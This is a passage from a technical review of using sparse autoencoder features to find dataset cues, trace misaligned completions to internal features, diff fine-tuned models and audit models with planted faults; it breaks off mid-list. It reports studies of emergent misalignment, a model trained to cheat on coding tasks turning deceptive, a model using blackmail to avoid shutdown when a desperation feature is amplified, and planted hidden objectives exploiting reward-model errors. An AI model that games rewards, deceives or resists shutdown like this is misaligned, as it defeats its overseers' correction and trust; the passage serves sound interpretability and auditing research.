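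A feature that gives only a weak signal can still be enough to start an audit. If it makes an auditor suspect a problem, she can collect examples and train a probe. AxBench illustrates this division of labour. Wu and colleagues trained supervised directions for 16,000 concepts, which shows that a large dictionary of detectors doesn't require an SAE, but they took their list of concepts from the labels of an SAE's features.

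## Finding faults in datasets

Faults in a model often come from its training data. If the examples of one class share an accidental cue, such as a punctuation mark, a classifier can learn the cue instead of the property its developers wanted. SAE features can help find such cues because investigators don't have to guess them beforehand and can check any suggested cue in the texts.

### How to compare two sets of texts

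Suppose an investigator wants to know how text collection A differs from collection B. She runs both through a language model that has an SAE and reduces each text x to one number per feature, fᵢ(x), for instance by max-pooling. For every feature i she then computes

Δᵢ = (average of fᵢ(x) over A) − (average of fᵢ(x) over B)

and sorts the features by the size of Δᵢ. Starting from the top, she reads each feature's label and the texts that activate it most strongly, and forms a guess about the cue. Finally she sets the SAE aside and counts how often the suspected cue occurs in the raw texts of A and B.

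A feature's average activation depends on both how often it fires and how strongly. A feature that fires with strength 10 in 5% of texts has the same average as one that fires with strength 1 in 50%. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) instead compares the share of texts in which each feature fires.

The final count guards against both bad labels and chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that anyone who screens thousands of features will find many accidental correlations. With 65,536 features and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 3,300 would seem to differ even if both collections came from the same source. The investigator should therefore count the cue in texts she did not use for the ranking.

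The SAE can come from a model that neither wrote the texts nor will be trained on them, because the auditor is studying the texts themselves. Smith and colleagues suggest checking a dataset with a model like Gemma 2, which has public SAEs, before training anything based on a larger model. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to read answers from models such as Grok-4, whose activations outsiders can't see.

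### Questions in the harmless prompts

The harmful prompts for DeepMind's harmful-intent detector came from HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. In an early version of the experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the prompts and found that all the harmful ones were instructions, while Alpaca also contained questions. The sets differed in other formatting too, such as prompts that ended in brackets, so the researchers made the formatting uniform before they trained their detectors.

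A linear probe trained on the original data could have relied partly on question marks without anyone noticing. Researchers normally validate a probe on held-out prompts from the same collections, where a question mark is still a sure sign of a harmless prompt, so the cue would have raised the validation score. Inspecting the probe's weights would not have revealed the problem either, because they are thousands of unlabelled numbers. The probe might have scored lower on harmful questions from other sources, but the researchers would still have had to work out why. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have caught the error with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts.

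### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

The labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in CoLA, an established dataset of English sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One of about a million features in a dictionary seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.76. The researchers read the sentences labeled grammatical on which the feature fired. These sentences included "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco".

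To provide an estimate of the number of errors, three language models judged 1,000 random sentences. Their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. The CoLA paper reports 13% disagreement in a similar check with native speakers.

The 25% figure is probably too high. Another sentence that both the feature and the majority vote rejected was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did". This is correct English, with the verb phrase moved forward for emphasis. The feature and the models seem to flag unusual sentences as well as ungrammatical ones.

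Kantamneni and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the original labels, using only this feature, 128 features, and an ordinary linear probe. Measured against the majority vote, all three were about equally accurate overall. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single feature did best and the linear probe worst. Training on the wrong labels could change the probe's direction but not the feature's, which would explain this result. But because overall accuracy was about equal, the single feature must have done worse on the remaining sentences. Part of its advantage may also come from sharing the models' bias against unusual sentences.

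### Finding the same faults with an ordinary probe

Kantamneni and colleagues later found the CoLA errors without an SAE. They listed the sentences labeled "grammatical" that the linear probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical. The list included the tobacco sentence and "Rub the cloth on the baby torn".

They got the same result on a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A single feature reached an AUROC of about 0.82 and fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This worked because, in the raw data, the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The feature's automatic label, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", would have misled anyone who did not look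 at the examples.

So an SAE isn't necessary for finding these faults. In both cases, though, the researchers found the fault with the SAE first and went back to the probe knowing what to look for. A punctuation problem in a list of tokens is much easier to recognise when you expect one.

Kantamneni and colleagues name two remaining advantages of SAEs. SAEs are convenient, because public sites such as Neuronpedia already provide labels and examples for many features. SAEs can also list several cues separately, whereas a probe adds everything up into one score. If a dataset has both a punctuation cue and a length cue, the probe's top examples may show only the stronger cue, or may be texts that happen to have both.

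Neither DeepMind's account nor this study measures how much time the SAE saves. A proper test would give investigators datasets with known faults, let some use an SAE and others read a probe's top examples, and count the faults found, false alarms raised and hours spent by each group.

### Describing how collections differ

The same procedure can describe differences between any two collections, including answers from two models. Jiang and colleagues first tested it on known differences, using film descriptions from different genres and one model's answers written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

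They then compared different models' answers to the same prompts. In the baselines, a language model listed the differences between pairs of answers, then summarised or clustered them. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the baselines cost 2 to 8 times as much. They also found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in a question 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models.

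A better baseline removed most of the SAE method's advantage in quality. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an improved language-model method with an adapted version of Jiang and colleagues' SAE method on 1,000 real user prompts, and tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 others. The two methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses were about equally interesting and applied about equally often, but they gave different kinds of description. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, while the language-model method reported tables that organise information. In another comparison, only the language-model method detected that a fine-tuned model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

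Kempf and colleagues scored quality, not cost, so the SAE may still be cheaper for large collections. They also note that their evaluation can't count differences that both methods missed.

### From a cue in the data to a habit in the model

Accidental links can also occur within a single collection. To find them, Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of features that appear in the same texts more often than chance would predict:

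NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of texts in which feature i fires, and p(i, j) is the share in which both features fire. The score is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that only fire together. If two features each fire in 1% of texts, they would both fire in 0.01% of texts by chance. If they both fire in 0.5%, the score is about 0.74. The researchers discard pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those connections are obvious.

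As a test, researchers hid 10 texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model that read the same texts found the combinations only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

They then examined 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for hope in the responses. In the examples, responses to some maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which explained the pairing. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that had generated the data. The language-model baseline had missed this pattern.

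Jiang and colleagues then tested Tulu 3 with new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a character. It sometimes used the phrase on coding questions too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never used the phrase.

This last test is necessary because a model may ignore a cue in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studies the same question without an SAE. A language model proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, which the researchers run on the training texts and then on held-out ones. For each pattern that holds up on the held-out texts, another model rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction shifts. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they confirmed that the classifier BERT relied on nine of ten cues,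 but RoBERTa on only six. The method can find only patterns that the language model proposes and that fit into a line of code.

### Proposing hypotheses about labelled text

A researcher may also want to know which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) present a method for this called HypotheSAEs. They train a small SAE, with roughly a thousand features, on embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. A regression with an L1 penalty picks the features that together best predict the outcome, and a language model labels them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about being surprised or shocked get more clicks.

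A feature may predict the outcome well while its label does not. Let Z mean that the feature fires and Ẑ that the text contains the concept in the label. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the gap in average outcome between texts with and without the property. Movva and colleagues prove that

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Precision and recall measure how well the label and the feature agree. Suppose the label and the feature each apply to 5% of headlines, and the feature's gap is 0.20. If precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is about 0.105, so the label's gap is at least 0.095. If both are 0.8, δ is about 0.21, which is larger than the feature's gap, so the label may have no gap. The significant gaps in the headline data were between 0.09 and 0.26, so even a fairly good label needs a separate test.

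They ran that test on three datasets: headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. A language model marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis, and the researchers counted the hypotheses that were still significant in a joint regression after correcting for the number of tests. The baselines included BERTopic, which groups texts by topic; NLParam, which trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its neurons; and HypoGeniC, which shows a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses.

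| Method | Significant hypotheses (of 60) | AUROC, headlines | AUROC, Congress | Time, Congress | Cost, Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 18 min | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 905 min | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 3 min | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 575 min | $11.02 |

To limit costs, Movva and colleagues gave NLParam and HypoGeniC only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches. HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but its best hypotheses, such as disappointment with the meal, mostly restated the rating. The comparison with NLParam is the most informative because NLParam, like an ordinary probe, learns its directions from the outcome. On the headlines, where both methods had all the training data, NLParam produced 5 significant hypotheses and HypotheSAEs produced 15. The grammar and punctuation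 cases each involved a single fault, so this result is better evidence that the SAE can separate many cues.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers control for background variables when selecting features.

### The argument for using SAEs on unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that the distinction between known and unknown concepts explains why SAEs disappoint in some studies and succeed in others. Many other methods can act on a concept that the researcher supplies, but in hypothesis generation she is trying to find the concept. An SAE gives her a long but manageable list of candidates, and she can pick those that meet her criterion.

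They add that an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. If a feature fires on only half of the headlines about surprise, a detector built on it misses the other half. But a researcher who gets the idea of surprise from the feature can then annotate all the headlines for surprise without using the feature.

That second point is convincing, but the distinction doesn't fit all the evidence. The faults in the grammar and human-or-AI datasets were also unknown concepts, and an ordinary probe could reveal them. Kempf and colleagues' language-model baseline also finds differences that nobody specified. HypotheSAEs, the main example of successful hypothesis generation, comes from the same five researchers as the position paper. The SAE's clearest advantage in these studies is screening many candidate concepts with little compute.

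Checking a hypothesis also catches only false alarms, because a difference that has no feature in the dictionary never produces a hypothesis to check. The public dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features but only 61,521 labels, possibly because Goodfire, which trained it, had removed many features for harmful content. An auditor using that dictionary could easily miss harmful material in a dataset.

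Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, address this problem for images. They built pairs of photo collections that differed in only a small share of the pictures. For example, both collections contained dogs, but one included some dogs with surfboards and the other some with motorcycles. Descriptions from an SAE had an average similarity of 0.548 to the true difference, against 0.298 for a method based on captions. To catch differences that the SAE's dictionary doesn't cover, they also trained a classifier to tell the two collections apart and had a model caption the few images that the classifier scored as most typical of each. This supplements the SAE and is close to reading a probe's top examples.

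## Tracing unwanted behaviour to its internal causes

A misleading cue in the training data does harm only if the model relies on it. Developers also often first notice a fault through a bad answer, with no suspicious dataset at hand, and have to work backwards to the cause. Attribution suits this task because it starts from a single output. Attribution scores for words or neurons often explain little, so researchers have begun to compute them for SAE features, which people can usually interpret.

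### Attribution to words and components

Attribution scores for the words in a text can reveal a simple shortcut. For example, a film review classifier can learn to ignore most of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". If nearly all of the attribution falls on the rating, the developer knows what to fix. But if a fine-tuned chat model responds to "hey I feel bored" with dangerous advice, scoring those four words can't explain the answer, because nothing in them is at fault.

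Attribution can also score layers, attention heads and neurons. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods for locating the components that matter most for a task, and attribution was among the best. But after locating a component, the developer still has to find out what it computes, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Word-level attribution also has known reliability problems. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested it by planting shortcuts in text classifiers. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts, let the tokens determine the label, and added these examples to the training data. Models trained on this mix classified new examples of the same kind almost perfectly, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, so the former must have used the tokens. A good attribution method should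 therefore rank those tokens first. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well on the language model BERT. On one film review, four common methods disagreed about the token "eastwood", scoring it highest, lowest or in the middle.

Attribution maps can also give false alarms. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some image classifiers to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and others not to. They measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that marks only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. On hand X-rays, plain gradient maps scored 0.65 for models that relied on the tag, but also 0.56 for models that did not. When the cue was a blurred background,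 the methods worked poorly even if the researchers knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for use. Participants who were not warned about possible cues did not conclusively reject the defective models, whichever explanations they saw. Among those who were warned, only the ones using a concept-based method rejected them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

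Mathematical results agree with the experiments. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large class of methods, including the popular Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can do better. Correlated inputs cause further problems. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that in 68% of 77 datasets, retraining a model with a different random seed changed which input SHAP ranked first.

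Changing the input is also an imperfect remedy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that a gradient may not predict the effect of a real change, and that deleting or masking a word can produce an input unlike anything the model saw in training. Attribution is still useful for choosing what to test, as long as the test is then run.

### Attribution on SAE features

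*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI scores features instead of words. Let C be a model's bad completion of a prompt, and let L be its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives C. L rises as C becomes less likely. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d a unit vector in the direction of a feature.

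The projection a · d measures how far the activation extends along the feature's direction. If the feature helped to cause C, then setting this projection to its average value, ā · d, should make C less likely and raise L. This is an ablation, and it moves the activation by

Δa = −((a − ā) · d) d

OpenAI's dictionary has about 2 million features, too many to ablate one by one, so the researchers use the gradient instead. If g is the gradient of L with respect to a, the change in L is approximately

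ΔL ≈ g · Δa = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

The right-hand side is the attribution. A negative g · d means that more of the feature would make C more likely. The other factor shows how far the feature's projection is above average on this prompt. Three invented features illustrate why both factors matter:

| Feature | g · d | (a − ā) · d | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.01 | 6 | 0.06 |
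| C | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by activation would put B first, although B hardly affects the completion. Ranking by gradient would put C first. C would be a good choice for steering the model towards the bad answer, but its activation wasn't above average on this prompt, so it can't explain what happened. Ranking by attribution puts A first. A's score of 0.5 means that ablating it would cut the probability of the completion by about 39%, since e^(−0.5) is about 0.61.

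For simplicity, Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the projection a · d instead of the strength that the SAE's encoder assigns. The two can differ, as in the French contract example, where the activation had a projection of 1.6 on the "French" direction even though the encoder set that feature to zero. The formula can therefore give a nonzero attribution to a feature that is inactive in the SAE. The formula would also work for any other direction, including the w of a linear probe.

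Most of what makes an answer likely has nothing to do with misbehaviour. Bad health advice in English depends on features for English and for health, and these would get high scores. To cancel them, OpenAI samples a good completion C′ from the same prompt and subtracts its attribution. A language model reads from left to right, so the prompt's activations are identical in both cases and only the gradients differ. With g′ as the gradient for C′, the difference is

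−((g − g′) · d)((a − ā) · d)

Suppose a health feature and a contempt feature both have activations 2.5 above average. The health feature has g · d = −0.2 for both completions, so its difference is zero. The contempt feature has −0.2 for the bad completion and +0.1 for the good one, so its difference is (0.1 − (−0.2)) × 2.5 = 0.75. OpenAI averages these differences over all tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of completions to reduce noise. This is possible because the same features occur in different prompts, whereas individual words often don't.

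The procedure works only with prompts that the model sometimes answers badly and sometimes well. Its scores also cover only the prompt's tokens, so they can miss a feature that becomes active only while the model is writing its answer.

The linear estimate was too high in the French contract example, but it can also be far too low. Suppose the output depends on a projection z through the S-shaped function s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and z is 5 on this input and 0 on average. Ablation lowers the output from 0.993 to 0.5, a drop of 0.49. But the curve is almost flat at 5, with a slope of about 0.0066, so the linear estimate is only 0.03, and a developer relying on it would probably discard the feature.

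Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the start and end values. With ten points from 0 to 4.5, the estimate becomes about 0.55. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that the simple estimate was accurate for most SAE features in a small model, but too low in the earliest layers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the slope changes.

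### OpenAI's two case studies

In the first case study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing examined a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had become misaligned far beyond health, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions and selected the 100 features with the largest attribution differences. Many of these features had directions close to those of output words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "satan".

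The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs in an undesirable way. Here the researchers used 148 pairs of completions and again kept the top 100 features.

As a separate check, the researchers steered the models with each feature. They subtracted the feature's direction in the faulty model to see whether the behaviour became rarer, and added it in a separate model without the fault to see whether the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the new completions. For comparison, they repeated this with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. In both case studies, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the behaviour in either direction, and its features had a larger average effect.

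That result is plausible, because attribution is used to find features that affect the bad completions, while a difference in activation may be a side effect of training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the gap to grow when broader training changes more behaviours at once. However, they compared two ways of choosing SAE features and didn't include any method that works without an SAE.

The same feature came first in both attribution rankings. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on the lists. The texts that activated it most strongly were long political arguments, as GPT-5's description said. But completions steered with the feature were provocative and aggressive, often with violent rhetoric, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. An auditor who read only a label based on the activating texts would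 probably have ignored it, so the differences that Liu and colleagues often found between input and output descriptions can affect an audit.

The 53% and 40% figures show that the feature can produce both faults in a healthy model, but not how much of the original misbehaviour it caused. The attribution scores are only linear estimates of that contribution. Testing a single steering strength can also mislead, since some features have opposite effects at different strengths.

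### Comparing two versions of a model

OpenAI's earlier method did not use attribution. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They used a single SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's pre-training data, and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that can elicit misaligned answers and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen.
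2. They kept about 1,000 features with large increases and steered the original model with each.
3. They selected the ten that most increased misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. They interpreted these ten features by reading the texts that activated them most.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Several other features were related to sarcasm. Subtracting these features' directions from the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to represent such characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplified these representations because they make bad advice more likely.

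The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment, becoming more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive. It perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. But the researchers had chosen the feature by studying misaligned models, so its false-alarm rate on other models is unknown.

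Steps 1 and 2 rely on prompts that bring out a known fault, and an auditor might not have such prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, which is few enough to read through. They did not test how to identify the causal features without a known behaviour to measure. They also describe their case as relatively easy because the fault was known, prominent and simple to reproduce, and came from a short period of fine-tuning.

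*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) has since reported similar features in four open models, after comparing versions of each. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. A search of a million web documents for texts linked to these features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

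A dictionary trained on the original model has no features for concepts that appear only after fine-tuning. A *crosscoder* addresses this by training one dictionary on both the original and fine-tuned models. Each feature has a single strength f but two directions, one for each model. If a feature's direction has length zero in the original model, the feature appears to represent something that fine-tuning introduced.

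Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these apparent differences are false. The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which for each feature is

f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where d_base and d_chat are the feature's directions in the base model and its chat version. This causes two kinds of error.

*Complete shrinkage* occurs when training removes a weak but real direction. It is an extreme form of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in an ordinary SAE. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 2 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the feature's strength is fixed at 1, and the penalty weight is 0.8. The penalty shortens each direction by half the penalty weight, 0.4, so the chat direction gets length 1.6 and the base direction gets 0, because a length can't be negative. The concept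 then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses two features, one for each model, to represent a concept the models share. If each direction has length 1 and each feature has strength 1, the penalty for a single shared feature is 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty for one base-only feature and one chat-only feature is also 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature, even though it is the correct description.

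Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that looked chat-only were not specific to the chat model by this test. BatchTopK largely solved the problem because it doesn't penalise vector lengths and it limits how many features can be active, which favours one shared feature over two separate ones.

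To test whether the features affected behaviour, they also added the chat-specific features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and compared its predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. They looked at the first few tokens of each response, where the two models differ most. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features that looked more chat-specific did no better than the rest. Over full responses, however, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the dictionary did. A crosscoder also can't show whether a concept is new or the model merely uses an old one on different occasions.

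Crosscoders can also miss real differences. A narrow fine-tuning run changes few activations, so features for the change contribute little to reconstruction, and a crosscoder with a limited number of features rarely learns them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models with known changes. A BatchTopK crosscoder found causally relevant features for only four. The paper's own version, which reserves features for differences and trains directly on the change in activations, succeeded on all ten. It found no differences between two identical copies of a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also relies on reserving features in advance for each model.

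Even this improved crosscoder did no better than an existing method that uses no SAE. That method gives an AI agent information about the difference in activations and lets it question the model. The agent method was about equally good on three types of change and better on the fourth, a preference for cats that a model had acquired from training on number sequences. The crosscoder's advantage was that it did not need an agent to question the model.

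### Removing a cue from a classifier

If a feature causes a fault, removing it should repair the model. Marks and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Gender predicted the profession perfectly in this training set, so the labels alone could not show the classifier which of the two it should learn. The researchers then took these steps:

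1. They used attribution to find the SAE features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. There were 67.
2. They read the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged whether it was relevant to the person's profession.
3. They ablated the 55 features they considered irrelevant, many of which concerned gender.
4. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier again on the same data with those features removed.

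They tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table below, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, and 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept-based probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
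| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same data as SHIFT could not separate gender from profession. The neuron comparison did worse than SHIFT, even though the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by using balanced labels to choose the neurons. They abandoned a version in which people judged neurons by inspecting them, because essentially none were interpretable.

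This is among the clearest evidence that SAE features can help fix a fault, but it comes from one cue, gender, in a model with 70 million parameters. The researchers who judged the features had also set up that cue themselves. Someone who didn't suspect gender might have judged some features differently, although a list of features about women would be a strong hint.

Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 features and error terms to explain most of Pythia's performance on matching verbs to subjects, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Later work has also weakened this case against neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neurons can give compact explanations too. In MIB, SAE features were no better than neurons for locating the variables a model uses in a task, and a supervised method did best.

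### What a probe reads and what the model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to test whether a model relies on the information that a probe reads. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". A linear probe on the same activations separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

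The researchers ranked all 16,384 features by |w · d|, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's, and again by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but 88 of the 100 features closest to the probe were not among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

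They then ablated groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. An equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features did change the probe's own output, and by much more than the shared features did. A comparison at a fixed size gave these averages:

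| What the researchers ablated | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by probe alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe direction | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The probe direction clearly affected the model's answers, but listing the features closest to it failed to explain this effect because the list ignores whether those features are active. The gradient ranking has the same weakness. Both results fit the reasoning behind OpenAI's formula, which multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, but Tiwari and colleagues did not test the formula.

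In a sample of 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. So the ablation made the model answer "False" more often but did not make it more honest. The study covers one model, one layer and one dictionary, and a second dictionary could give different groups of features.

Features with similar labels can also have different effects. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that models how features in one layer affect later ones. Two features responded to green and promoted words for green. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass and suppressed one feature, the answer changed from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other feature left that answer unchanged but altered the answer to a question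 about the hexadecimal code for green. This second feature's strongest connections were to later features for such codes.

The researchers tested whether these connections help predict which feature will steer a model. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group had an effect on a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Given only the texts that activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355.

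The same problem arose in a safety test in which a model can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 use blackmail when the researchers amplified it. Judging by their connections, that feature seemed to relate to acting on desperation and the others to discussing it. Anthropic describes these findings as preliminary, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate. The findings are still a good reason to test every promising feature by intervention, however convincing its label.

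### The missing comparison with simple directions

None of these experiments shows that a developer needs an SAE to find a direction that controls a fault. She could instead train a linear probe on activations from good and bad completions, or subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other, and steer the model along the resulting direction. OpenAI's case studies don't report testing these alternatives. Wang and colleagues write that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they give no measurements.

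Some evidence suggests that simple directions will do well. In AxBench, difference-in-means steered better than SAE features, although linear probes did worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Soligo and colleagues that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. If so, comparing activations should reveal that direction without a dictionary. Tiwari and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison and found that the probe direction did at least as well as any group of 16 features. But they used ablation on a true-or-false task, which may not predict how well a direction steers free-form answers.

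A fair test would use the same pairs of completions to choose an SAE feature, a probe direction and a difference of averages. Researchers would steer with each of these, and with random directions, at several strengths. They would allow each method the same share of incoherent answers and use graders who don't know which method produced each answer. If the probe direction and the difference of averages steered as well as the SAE feature, the SAE could still help by splitting a fault into parts that a person can name, such as toxic speech and sarcasm. To measure that benefit, a second experiment would have developers try to explain the same fault with and without the feature labels.

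## Audits of models with planted faults

Unlike a developer tracing a known fault, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or she missed a problem. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is. Because the researchers know the fault, they can measure how often auditors find it with and without SAE features.

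### A model with one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) reported the best-known test of this kind, a blind auditing game at Anthropic. The planted fault concerned reward models, which are networks that imitate human judgements to score a chat model's answers during training. These scores contain errors, and a chat model that learned about the errors could exploit them at the user's expense.

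Marks and colleagues planted this fault in Claude 3.5 Haiku in three steps:

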